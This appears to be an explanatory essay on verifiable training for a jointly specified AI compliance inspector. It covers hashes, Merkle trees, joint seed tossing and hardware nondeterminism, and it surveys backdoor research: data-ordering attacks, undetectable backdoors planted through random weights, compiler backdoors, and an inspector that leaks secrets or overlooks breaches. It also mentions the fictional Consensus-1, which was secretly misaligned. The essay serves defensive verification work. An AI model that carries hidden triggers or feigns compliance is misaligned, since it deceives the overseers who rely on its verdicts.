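# Verifiable training for an AI inspector that rival parties specify together

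## Why rivals would check how an inspector was trained

Verifiable training is a set of methods that let those who train an AI model give others evidence of the data, code and settings they used. The methods come from machine learning, cryptography and chip design. They matter most when the people who must rely on a model distrust the people who trained it. A demanding case is an agreement between rival powers that uses a single AI model to check whether each of them complies.

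Suppose two rival states, A and B, have agreed to limit AI development. Each must report every large model it trains and may use only models on a shared list of approved ones. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of an inspection scheme for countries such as the United States and China, includes rules of this kind as examples. Both states keep records of what the chips in their data centers do, much as in a proposal in War on the Rocks, where laboratories and cloud providers generate tamper-evident records for a jointly governed secretariat. The records contain trade secrets, customers' data and perhaps military work, so neither state wants the other's officials to read them. A and B therefore adopt a shared inspector, a language model of about 8 billion parameters that runs in a sealed facility, reads both states' records and outputs only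 reports of breaches.

Ordinary software could do part of this job, like looking up a model on a list, but it takes judgment to decide whether a model's outputs amount to a forbidden use, such as a covert influence campaign. Such screening is expected to cover millions of computing jobs a day, according to the system overview. The example remains hypothetical. The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS (2026), a research center at Tsinghua University. But a writer for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that binding, enforceable agreements are "probably not possible right now".

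State A has several reasons to worry about the inspector. It may overlook B's violations, perhaps because B's engineers helped train it and supplied examples that labeled B's way of logging a forbidden run "harmless". It may leak A's secrets by working fragments of them into the wording of a report. Or it may contain a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a secret trigger, so that it passes any record as clean when the file name contains a certain string. B has the same worries about A. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists "verification backdoors" among the risks of cooperation, meaning weaknesses that a rival covertly inserts into jointly developed tools to feign compliance.

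Of these dangers, leaks are the easiest to limit. If the facility releases only a yes or a no, each answer carries at most one bit, whatever happens inside. That limit does not prevent the inspector from answering "no breach" when there is one, because a wrong answer is also a single yes or no. Testing will find some of these faults, but if a fault appears only in response to a specific trigger, a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it. The two states therefore have a reason to check how the model was trained as well as how it behaves.

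### Proposals, a fiction and some prototypes

The clearest proposal for using a model as a neutral go-between is *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025). It begins with a classic puzzle of cryptography, in which two millionaires want to learn who is richer without revealing their wealth. Cryptographic protocols solve this puzzle, but they suit only tasks that can be written as a precise circuit, and they become impractical as the task grows. Shumailov and colleagues propose that the parties instead agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on what may go in and come out. In one of their examples, a regulator and a business choose a model that reads the business's code and database and can output only YES or NO to say whether the business stores private data unsafely. If the business were a state, this model would be nearly the same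 as A and B's inspector.

Their design needs a capable, trustworthy model that retains nothing between uses, and strict control over where information flows. They describe all of these requirements as only partly achievable. They assume that an initial vetting has already cleared the model of known vulnerabilities and backdoors, but they don't say how two parties who distrust each other would carry out that vetting. Verifiable training is one possible method.

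Other proposals deal mainly with where an inspector would work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data center, verified by both sides, that can run privacy-preserving checks. They think rules on AI in data centers could become verifiable within a few years, given serious effort. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification, from security features in chips to whistleblower programs, and caution that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have never been stress-tested. The system overview does put "inspector agents" inside its sealed environment, but it lists backdoor detection as an open research question, on the assumption that verifying training against backdoors is not yet mature.

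In September 2025 President Trump made a similar promise, telling the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" for the treaty that bans biological weapons, but he gave little detail. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, states are unlikely to accept black-box judgments of their compliance, and some will resist a system that one country or company appears to control.

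The best-known AI built jointly by rivals is Consensus-1, which is fictional and comes from AI 2027, a scenario of the coming years. In the scenario, the United States and China end an arms race by replacing their superintelligent AIs with a common successor, which those AIs design together under the motto "trust, but verify". International monitors watch the replacement. The deal is a sham, because both AIs have goals their makers never intended and Consensus-1 inherits them. AI 2027 nonetheless takes the technique seriously, describing in a side note how binding a new AI to a treaty is impossible today but easy once people can reliably align such systems. Even if the monitors had checked Consensus-1's training perfectly, they would have confirmed that it followed the agreed design, because the fault was in the design itself.

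Existing systems are much more modest. *Auditor in a box* describes a working prototype in which two parties sign a plan and an open model then executes it inside attested hardware, a chip that signs a statement of which code it ran. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* applies the same arrangement to AI companies that monitor their customers' chats. Both parties must sign any change to what the company may look for. The prototype's builder admits that anyone can currently sign in as both demonstration parties and see each side's data, and that no hostile counterparty has tried to break it.

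Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a proof of concept for several parties who distrust one another. Its protections against leaks reduced performance on other tasks by less than 6 percentage points, but they assume that everyone trusts the chip maker. The language-model auditor in *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) reads private files and returns only True, False, Unsure or Error. The work closest to the running example is a demonstration that the system overview credits to Hausenloy and Li, who gave Anthropic's Claude readings of power, memory, clock speed and temperature from AI chips and had it judge whether the chips were training a model or running one. All this work concerns a model's surroundings and outputs. Nobody has publicly reported two rival states training an inspector together.

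### The arms-control precedent

Arms control has met the same problem with simpler machines. An inspector who wants to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead needs to measure its radiation, but the full measurement could reveal how the weapon works. Engineers therefore built devices that stand between the measurement and the inspector. One of them, CIVET, analyzed the detector data with jointly developed software on simple hardware open to inspection, and showed the inspector only a go or a no-go. A similar device, TRIS, used custom hardware for a single logical operation. According to the system overview, researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely minimal chips. *If you can't trust then verify* adds that the United States and Russia never settled on a common chip design, though each was willing to trust its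 own. Rivals also usually don't share an inspector. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, counted 61 verification mechanisms in two-party arms agreements, and in 58 of them the parties inspect each other directly. An AI inspector would depart from that practice. CIVET was acceptable because engineers could read its software, but nobody can read an AI inspector's 8 billion parameters and say what they will do.

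### What happens in a training run

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input text to predict what comes next. Training usually starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step, the computer runs the model on a small set of training examples, called a batch, and summarizes the prediction errors as one number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, if a weight is 0.500, its gradient is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new value is 0.500 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.480. A training run consists of many thousands of these gradient steps.

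In practice, the size of each move also depends on running averages of earlier gradients. These averages form the optimizer state, and without them nobody can resume a run exactly where it stopped. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer state at one step. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two averages per weight, so a checkpoint stores three numbers for each of the inspector's 8 billion weights. At four bytes a number, that is about 96 gigabytes.

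The training program also sets the starting weights and shuffles the data at random. It computes these choices from a single number, the seed, so anyone who knows the seed can repeat them. Developers generally train a model in two stages. In pretraining it learns to predict a huge and varied body of text, and in fine-tuning it learns a particular task from a smaller, chosen set of examples. For the inspector, those examples might be sample data-center records labeled with the correct verdict. Both stages consist of the same kind of step, and a cheat could interfere in either.

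One line describes the whole process:

W(t+1) = g(W(t), batch(t), settings)

Here W(t) stands for the weights and optimizer state after t steps, g is the code that performs one step, and the settings include the step size and the other choices that the developers fix. A complete run applies g repeatedly, from the starting weights W(0) to the final weights W(T). Anyone who has W(0), all the batches, the code and the settings can therefore recompute W(T) without trusting the trainer. With the same code and settings, someone who has only the checkpoints at steps 5,000 and 6,000 and the batches used between them can check those thousand steps. Both checks are harder in practice because of how chips round their arithmetic.

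### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

The two states also need a way to detect any later change to these files. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 256 bits long in a common version. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different string, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct two files that share one. Publishing a file's hash therefore commits the publisher to its contents while revealing practically nothing about them. When the file comes out later, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. If outsiders could guess the contents, the publisher adds random digits to the file before hashing it, so that nobody can confirm a guess.

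The system overview uses hashes to check data-center records. Devices on the network send the other side only hashes of the data, and the other side may later demand the data behind a random selection of the hashes. An operator that cannot produce matching data fails the check.

The trainer might commit to a million training documents for the inspector, while a verifier may want to see only one. A Merkle tree keeps the proof for that one document small. The trainer hashes every document, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the trainer to every document and its position. To prove that a document belongs to the set, the trainer provides it along with the neighboring hash at each level of the tree. A million documents need 20 levels, so the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The root does not prove that the training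 run used the documents or that they are any good.

### Effort, provenance and behavior

Verifying a model can mean checking any of three claims. An effort claim is that the trainer used a certain amount of computing. A provenance claim is that the weights came from the specification, meaning the agreed data, data order, code, settings, seeds and starting weights. A behavior claim is that the finished model does its job well and honestly. Baker and colleagues similarly separate checking that a model was generated as claimed from checking that it has the required properties, and treat accounting for all use of computing power as a further task.

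Any of these claims can hold while another fails. A trainer may do the full amount of computing but on different data. A faithful run may produce a bad inspector because the agreed data were bad, which is essentially what happened with Consensus-1. A well-behaved model may come from data that nobody agreed to. Some methods started out as evidence of effort, including proof-of-learning, in which a verifier re-runs parts of a logged training run. Their origin matters when A and B consider adopting them.

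A and B need provenance, meaning proof that the weights came from the specification. They could then argue about the specification instead of the weights, which they cannot read. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, lists the claim that training follows agreed code and data among those a verification system might check. Proving that training included nothing else is harder. *Auditor in a box* distinguishes proof that a declared activity takes place from proof that nothing else does, and a backdoor would come from undeclared training, such as a few hundred extra documents or a short burst of extra steps at the end. Still, confirming that a model came from a given dataset is easier than working out its training data from the model alone.

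### Who might cheat

The trainer, which runs the training computation, has the most direct opportunity to tamper with the inspector. It could add documents to the data, continue the run on its own examples, or edit the weights afterwards, and then present the log of a clean run. Each state is a verifier, which checks the trainer's claim. The trainer may belong to one of the two states or secretly work for it. The worst case assumed in the system overview is a government that colludes with all its domestic companies and has the most advanced hacking skills in the world.

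A state that does no training can also cheat. It might hide a weakness in code that both sides wrote, dispute an honest result to discredit the inspector, or use its rights as a verifier to steal secrets. The chip maker might cheat as well. Researchers have altered the chemical doping of a chip during manufacture to create a hidden flaw that even an electron microscope can hardly detect. Attested hardware depends on a key that the maker installs, so a state that distrusts the maker, or the government behind it, has little reason to trust the hardware's signature.

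Perfect security against all of them is not achievable, but it may not be necessary. States that sign such an agreement presumably want to stay in it, and would cheat only if they expected not to be caught. The system overview uses a rule for such covert adversaries from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell: cheating is not worthwhile when p × C > G, where p is the chance of detection, C the loss from being caught and G the expected gain. If the loss is a thousand times the gain, a detection chance above one in a thousand is enough. Proving guilt is difficult because a failed check may come from tampering, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If the states treat every failure as malice, false alarms will destroy the agreement, and if they accept every excuse, C shrinks. They need a procedure for telling the cases apart before the first failure.

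The choice of method then depends mainly on which data and chips the verifiers have. If both states have all the training data and enough chips they trust, each can re-run the training itself and compare the result. If one of them lacks the chips, or if A wants the inspector to learn from real records that it will not show to B, at least one side cannot re-run all of the training. That side must instead check samples of the trainer's log, or rely on a cryptographic proof or attested hardware. MIRI's *Summary* of verification mechanisms suggests a compromise for data-center logs in general, re-running a fraction of the work on hardware that both sides trust, though such hardware has been hard to obtain in arms control. A and B have some control over which case applies, because they can restrict the inspector's training to material that both may see, and any state whose data centers are worth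 inspecting should be able to afford a run for 8 billion parameters.

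## Agreeing on data, code and random seeds before training

Even if A and B train the inspector only on material that both may see, they must still specify the exact computation. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that anyone who trains a large model keep a transcript of the data, settings and checkpoints, so that a rival government could later check which run produced the weights. Under that scheme the trainer decides what goes into the run, whereas A and B must both accept every item before the first training step.

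### What the specification contains

A specification is complete when two teams would carry out the same computation from it without communicating. Ordinary training recipes fall well short of this. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the detail needed. It describes a language model with 1.6 billion parameters whose training steps outsiders can re-run exactly.

| Item | What the parties must settle | Choice in Open-1B |
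|---|---|---|
| Dataset and filters | Sources, versions, rules for dropping documents | Four public collections, about 450 billion tokens; three filters |
| Tokenizer | How to cut text into numbered pieces (tokens) | 128,256 possible tokens |
| Data order | The rule that turns a seed into a sequence | A shuffle computed from the seed |
| Architecture | Number, size and type of layers | 24 layers |
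| Optimizer and schedule | Update rule, step size over time, batch size | AdamW; the step size rises for 667 steps, then falls to a tenth of its peak |
| Number formats | Precision of weights, gradients and optimizer state | 16-bit weights, 32-bit optimizer averages, 8-bit arithmetic in most layers |
| Software | Code, libraries, compiler | A purpose-built library of reproducible operations |
| Starting weights | Random weights or an existing model | Random, from seed 42 |
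| Stopping rule | When the run ends | After 400 billion tokens |
| Crashes and anomalies | Where to resume, which steps to skip | Resume from a checkpoint; skip five steps if the gradient is abnormally large |

Several of these items involve further choices. One of Open-1B's filters is a trained classifier that keeps only web pages it scores as educational. A and B could fix the classifier's version and threshold or, more simply, commit to the text that survives the filter. A dishonest party could build a tokenizer that gives some rare string its own token, which would make a convenient trigger. Agreeing on numerical precision is not enough, because chips round their results and the order in which they add numbers changes the last digits. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, therefore propose a machine-readable specification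 with fields for the rounding rule, the order of additions, the chip model and the exact routine that multiplies matrices.

Rules for handling problems in a training run limit the operator's discretion. Open-1B's training stopped and resumed several times, which left seven segments. Each new segment began from an earlier checkpoint, and the team compared hashes on the steps that two segments had in common. The rule for skipping steps took effect twice in 80,957 steps. An operator who made such decisions during training could skip the batches that teach the inspector to recognize B's violations. Without a fixed stopping rule, an operator could also choose the final model from hundreds of checkpoints.

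### One commitment for everything

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combine the pieces into a single published value:

C = H( H(description) ‖ root(data) ‖ root(W(0)) )

H stands for hashing, ‖ means "joined end to end", and the roots belong to two Merkle trees, one over the data and one over the starting weights. The scheme needs no separate hash of the code, because its description defines every operation in a training step and its checker rejects any operation outside a fixed vocabulary. Converting ordinary training code into such a description remains an open problem, so A and B would probably hash the code itself. The random starting weights depend on the seed, which the parties should not have until they have fixed everything else. They can first commit to the data, the code and the rule for generating weights, then add the hash of the weights once they have the seed.

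As a toy example of the tree, suppose the inspector's fine-tuning set has only eight documents and each hash is a two-digit number instead of 256 bits. Combining two hashes means adding three times the left one to seven times the right one and keeping the last two digits.

| Level | Values, left to right |
|---|---|
| Documents 1 to 8 | 14, 60, 37, 90, 25, 68, 42, 76 |
| Pairs | 62, 41, 51, 58 |
| Groups of four | 73, 59 |
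| Root | 32 |

The first pair gives 3 × 14 + 7 × 60 = 462, so its value is 62. A and B publish only the root, 32. To prove later that document 6 belongs to the set, the trainer shows the document and the three neighboring values 25, 58 and 73. The verifier hashes the document to get 68, combines 25 with 68 to get 51, 51 with 58 to get 59, and 73 with 59 to get 32, which matches the published root. If the trainer had replaced document 6 with one that hashes to 69, the same steps would give 79. Swapping documents 5 and 6 would change the root to 20, so the root fixes the documents' order as well as their contents. Real hashes are much longer because a cheat could find a matching substitute for a two-digit hash in about a hundred tries.

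### Why neither side may choose the randomness

Training uses random numbers for more than setting the starting weights and shuffling the data. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) lists the division of data into training and test sets, random alterations of training examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Whoever controls these numbers can influence the model without changing the agreed data or code.

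Data order matters because each training step starts from the weights the previous step left. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) works out the effect over one epoch, or one pass through the data. To a first approximation, the weights move by the sum of all the gradients, whatever the order. A correction proportional to the square of the step size does depend on the order, and the attacker tries to make it large. Calculating this correction directly takes a lot of computation, so the attack sorts the examples by their loss instead.

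They tested this on small image and text classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a standard network reached 90.5% accuracy on test images. When the attacker rearranged the examples among the batches, it reached at most 31%. A classifier of news topics fell from 91% to between 57% and 89%, depending on the pattern of rearrangement. Reordering whole batches lowered the image model's accuracy by about 11 or 12 points but barely affected the news classifier. In one experiment, the model's accuracy was 3 points lower ninety epochs after a single malicious epoch.

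Shumailov and colleagues also planted a backdoor using only genuine, correctly labeled images. They searched for batches of ordinary images whose combined gradient resembled that of images carrying a trigger. After ten such batches, a network gave the attacker's chosen answer for 91% of test images that carried a flag-like pattern, compared with 99% when the attacker could alter the training images. The rate fell from 91% to between 49% and 68% when the attacker could not see the model, and a different trigger worked poorly in both settings. This attack repeats some examples and omits others, so a rule that every example appears exactly once per epoch would have blocked it in this form.

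The evidence for subtler reordering is mixed. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) moved 100 of 60,000 images of handwritten digits to the front of the training order, and accuracy after five epochs fell from 95.93% to 95.04%. They ran each condition only once, so the drop could be ordinary variation between runs. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reports a more worrying effect: an adversary who chooses the data order can control the gaps in a model's performance between groups of people within one epoch. For an inspector, the groups would be A's records and B's records, and a cheat would rather make the inspector lenient toward one side than worse overall. None of these experiments used a language model close to the inspector's size.

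A trainer who controls the starting weights can mount a different attack. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates it on random Fourier features, a simple learning method in which the first layer of a network consists of fixed random numbers and only the last layer is trained. The cheating trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but draws the first layer from a disguised distribution that hides a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can flip the model's answer by adding it to an input, which changes the input only slightly. The paper proves that no efficient test can tell the tampered network from an honest one, even given all the weights and training data, provided that certain lattice problems used in cryptography are hard. It also gives a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer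 of ReLU units, a common kind of artificial neuron.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) have since built the attack with two ordinary numerical libraries, in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their statistical tests found no sign of the tampering. Collins works at a laboratory of the US National Security Agency. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to certain deep networks whose first layer is random and frozen. Their version resists detection even by a tester with unlimited computing power, and it lets the key's holder find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. They also point out that an outsider can efficiently find stronger manipulated inputs for the original cosine network without knowing the secret.

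The inspector is a different kind of model because gradient descent would change all of its weights over thousands of steps. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether these hidden patterns can survive such training, and Collins and colleagues did not test it. The result still shows a gap in any scheme that checks only data and code, because a trainer could prove that it ran the right algorithm on the right data and still have planted the backdoor through the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the randomness, that the trainer prove it drew the numbers honestly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, toss coins together. The joint toss suits rivals best, because if A alone supplied the numbers, B would worry that A had used them to plant a backdoor.

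### Tossing a coin between rivals

The usual method comes from Manuel Blum's 1981 protocol for tossing a coin by telephone. Adapted to A and B, it has four steps.

1. A and B publish the commitment C to the data, code and settings.
2. A picks a random 256-bit number a, and B picks b. Each keeps its number secret and publishes a hash of it, computed together with the party's own name.
3. Once both hashes are public, both parties reveal their numbers, and each checks that the other's number matches its hash.
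4. Both compute the seed s = H(C ‖ a ‖ b). The training program derives the starting weights, the data order and all other random choices from s.

B commits to b before it learns a, so if a is random, B can't predict or steer the seed. Each side needs to trust only its own number. Including the names in the hashes stops B from copying A's hash and later revealing A's number as its own. Under some ways of combining the numbers, that would fix the result in advance.

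Commitment C has to come before anyone knows the data order, because otherwise B could write documents to suit their places in that order. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) prevents this by computing the seed from hashes of all the training data, so that changing one bit of one document reshuffles all of it. Open-1B's fixed seed of 42 doesn't stop an outsider from re-running the training, but it wouldn't protect rivals from each other in this way.

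The toss has a weakness at step 3. If A reveals first, B can compute the seed and, if B dislikes it, claim a network failure and refuse to reveal. If the parties then start again, B gets a second draw. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no two-party protocol can remove this kind of advantage completely, though more rounds of messages can shrink it. A and B could treat a refusal as a breach of the agreement, but then a real network failure would count as a breach too.

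Public randomness beacons, which publish a fresh random value at regular intervals, offer a better remedy. The US standards agency NIST runs one, and a group of companies and universities runs another, called drand. A and B agree which future beacon value to include in the seed, and reveal a and b before it appears. A party that stops early then does so without knowing the result. A dishonest beacon operator who has seen a and b could try many values and publish the one that gives a convenient seed, and few rivals of the United States would rely on NIST not to do this. In drand, the operators jointly sign the number of each round, and the random value is derived from the signature. Only one valid signature exists per round, so if enough operators colluded they could learn the value early but not choose it.

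### Seed shopping

A party that can try many seeds in private can then propose the one it likes. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) calls this seed hacking when researchers do it while comparing training methods. Choi and colleagues' formula lets a trainer do the same, because the trainer may add a 32-bit number of its own choice, which gives about 4.3 billion possible seeds for the same data. Even without that number, whoever adds the last document could try harmless variants of it, such as one with an extra space, until the hash gives a seed they like.

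How much a party gains by shopping for a seed depends on its goal. Choosing among 4.3 billion seeds gives it 32 bits of influence over the order of the data, while specifying one order of 100,000 fine-tuning examples takes about 1.5 million bits. It might find a seed that puts two chosen examples at the end of the run, but almost certainly not three. Shumailov and colleagues gave their attacker far more control.

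Shopping for behavior takes more computation, because the shopper must train a model for each seed. If one run in a thousand produces an inspector that overlooks a certain kind of record, a shopper who trains 100 models has about a 10% chance of finding one, and training 1,000 raises the chance to 63%. This may be feasible if the training is only a short fine-tuning run.

Average performance seems to vary little between seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers 45 new training runs with nine new seeds at each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters, reports highly consistent training with some outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models trained from different seeds diverge early in training, and that larger models later become more alike again while smaller ones never do. Predictions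 of rare words were less stable than predictions of common ones, so a rare behavior may differ more between seeds than average scores suggest.

A joint toss prevents seed shopping only if the parties toss once. If they may toss again whenever a run fails, either side can reject a run it dislikes by calling it a failure. They can avoid this by deriving a numbered list of backup seeds from s and agreeing on a numerical test for failure, such as a loss above a stated value at a stated step.

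### Random weights or an existing model

The simplest starting point is a set of random weights computed from the joint seed. The record is then complete, because everything the inspector learned came from the committed data. However, this requires pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch.

Fine-tuning an existing base model takes much less compute than training from scratch, but the parties generally cannot check how the base model was trained. If they hash its weights and list them as W(0), later checks will show that the inspector came from this base model and the agreed fine-tuning, but not what the base model's makers put into it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the method of Goldwasser and colleagues to pre-trained classifiers with many layers by adding a hidden pattern to finished weights. Its proof compares the tampered model to clean copies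 with random noise added, because nobody can write down the distribution that trained weights follow. Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues describe another kind, built from digital signatures, that can survive any number of gradient steps, although someone who examines the weights might notice it.

Open-1B, a base model whose pretraining anyone can re-run, is a possible compromise. However, it is a fifth of the inspector's size and averaged 25.4 on benchmarks, while a comparable open model trained on ten times as much text averaged 31.9.

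### Teachers, human labels and reinforcement learning

Each later stage of training needs its own commitment and seed. Choi and colleagues describe this for a trainer that receives datasets one after another, and warn that each dataset must be large enough that nobody can search through its possible orderings.

Some training stages use material that does not exist when the parties sign the first commitment. For example, developers often have a stronger model, called a teacher, write training examples for a weaker one. A and B can treat the teacher's output as ordinary data and commit to the finished text, which makes it simple to re-run the training but gives no evidence of how the text was produced. Alternatively, they can specify how the text is generated by committing to the prompts, the sampling seed and a hash of the teacher's weights. They would then have to trust the teacher's history,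 much as they would a base model's. In either case, the text they agree on could still be harmful.

Nobody can re-run a human judgment, so if experts label sample records as "breach" or "no breach", the parties have to collect the labels before the toss and commit to both the labels and the instructions the experts followed. They also have to decide what to do when A's experts and B's disagree. Dropping the disputed records is easy, but it removes the cases where the inspector most needs training examples.

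Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from a score for each, is the hardest stage to fix in advance. The training examples depend on the model's changing weights, so the parties can commit beforehand only to the procedure: the prompts, the scoring model or program, the sampling rule, and any software the model may use while answering. The trainer would then commit to each batch of answers as the model produces it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave reinforcement learning out of their design and list it as an open problem. A and B could reasonably do without it, because an inspector that returns verdicts on records can learn from labeled examples.

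### Trusting the software

A and B can read the agreed source code, but the chips run a binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from it. A dishonest operator could compile different code. Reproducible builds address this. Both states remove incidental differences such as time stamps and file paths, compile the same source with the same version of the compiler, and check that the two binaries have the same hash.

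The random number generator needs particular attention, since a sound seed is useless if a library ignores it. Prabhu and colleagues found that popular machine-learning frameworks differ widely in how they set seeds, and that some derive them from a fixed string or the system clock. They also warn that an attacker could compromise a library to manipulate its random numbers. Even without tampering, Donaghy and colleagues note, one seed gives three different sequences on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip. They solve this by computing each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. Two states could write such a generator independently and compare outputs.

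Reproducible builds do not help if both states use the same corrupt compiler. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described a compiler that recognizes the login program and adds a secret password when compiling it. The compiler also recognizes its own source code and inserts both tricks into each new version of itself. The attacker can then delete every trace from the source, and the backdoor will remain in each new binary even though anyone who reads the code will find nothing wrong.

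The computer scientist David Wheeler developed a way to detect hidden tricks like Thompson's, called diverse double-compiling. The checker first compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, though its instructions will differ because a different compiler produced it. The checker then uses that result to compile the same source again. If the suspect binary was built faithfully from that source and always gives the same output for the same input, the second result will match it bit for bit. A hidden trick would show up as a mismatch, unless the second compiler carried the same trick. The second compiler may be slow or crude, and each state can supply its own.

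The method needs source code, and Nvidia does not publish the source of the matrix routines that most AI training relies on. A and B could commit to the hash of such a library, but this would show only that both are using the same closed file. Donaghy and colleagues wrote their own open replacements for the operations in their model, and the two states could do the same for the inspector, though these would run somewhat slower.

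## Why the same training run gives different results on different chips

Two honest teams that follow the same specification, down to the data and the random seed, usually finish with different values for the model's 8 billion weights, and most of the difference starts with rounding.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Training programs store most numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The 16-bit format keeps about three decimal digits, and its largest value is 65,504. Near that value, the numbers it can represent are 32 apart, so a chip rounds 65,503 to 65,504.

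Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, use these limits to add 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in two ways:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the total can depend on how the terms are grouped. In 16-bit floating point, for example, −65,504 + 1 is rounded from −65,503 back to −65,504, so the 1 disappears. In a test from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

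Training consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which is made up of many dot products. To compute a dot product, a chip multiplies two lists item by item and adds up the results. Badash and colleagues give the example of (65,504, 1, −65,504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), whose dot product is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 returns 0.0020, but its L40S returns 0. Both are graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip that does most AI training.

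The order of addition alone can produce both answers. Suppose the chip keeps its sums in 32 bits, so the numbers it can represent near 65,504 are about 0.004 apart. If it adds neighboring products first, 65,504 + 0.001 rounds to 65,504 and −65,504 + 0.001 rounds to −65,504, so the total is 0. If it adds the two large products first, they cancel, and adding the two small ones gives 0.002. Adding from left to right gives 0.001. Order may not fully explain the difference here, because Badash and colleagues also found that the A100 and L40S generations add numbers in the same structure.

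### Determinism and bitwise reproducibility

A GPU normally adds the numbers in a matrix multiplication in the same order on each run, though that order is complicated. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical down to the last bit. This contradicts the common belief that GPU arithmetic is random in itself because thousands of threads run at once and finish in an unpredictable order.

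A computation is deterministic if it gives identical bits every time it runs on the same machine with the same setup. Most GPU operations are deterministic. Bitwise reproducibility is stronger and requires identical bits even on different hardware or a different number of chips. Thinking Machines showed the difference by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, in sums whose terms run up to a million. Each version gave the same result every time, but the software divided the work differently for the larger batch.

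If A and B used identical chips, software and machine layouts, determinism would be enough for them to compare results. Rivals who each insist on using their own chips need bitwise reproducibility across those chips.

### Where the variation comes from

Thread order does matter in one important place, the gradient computation for attention, which is the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. A popular fast routine for this computation lets many threads add to the same total at once. The threads add in the order they finish, which can change from run to run. Thinking Machines identified this as the only such operation in common use in language models that can't be avoided without a significant loss of speed.

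Software libraries also contain several programs, called kernels, for the same operation, and these add numbers in different orders. Automatic tuning picks a kernel based on the shape of the data, the hardware and timing measurements (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, *CertiSum*, 2026), so a small change in timing can change the order in which the numbers are added.

Large runs split each batch across many GPUs, which then combine their gradients. The communication library sets the order of these additions based on the size of the messages, the number of GPUs and the layout of the network. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, describes how a failed network card or a drop in bandwidth can change that order. The same training job gave different loss curves on different network layouts.

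Changing the number of GPUs affects how the program splits its sums, and so where it rounds. Dividing a batch into smaller pieces, called micro-batches, to fit into memory has the same effect. Zheng and colleagues repeated a 128-GPU job on 64 GPUs to look for a defective chip, and found that halving the number of GPUs changed the loss more than the defect did.

Chips also differ in how often they round. Ordinarily, a chip multiplies two numbers, rounds, adds a third and rounds again. A fused multiply-add does both operations but rounds only once. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.0100 if the chip rounds the product to 5.61 first, and to 0.0088 if it rounds only at the end. Many AI chips add several products in one step. The specification for one popular 4-bit format leaves the precision, rounding and order of these sums to the chip maker, so Rhyner and colleagues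 note that two chips can both comply and still return different bits.

Very small numbers cause a similar problem. In the 16-bit format, values below about 0.00006 are subnormal, meaning they have fewer digits of precision the closer they are to zero. Some chips and settings replace them with zero to save time. One machine would then keep a gradient of 0.00001 while another would set it to zero.

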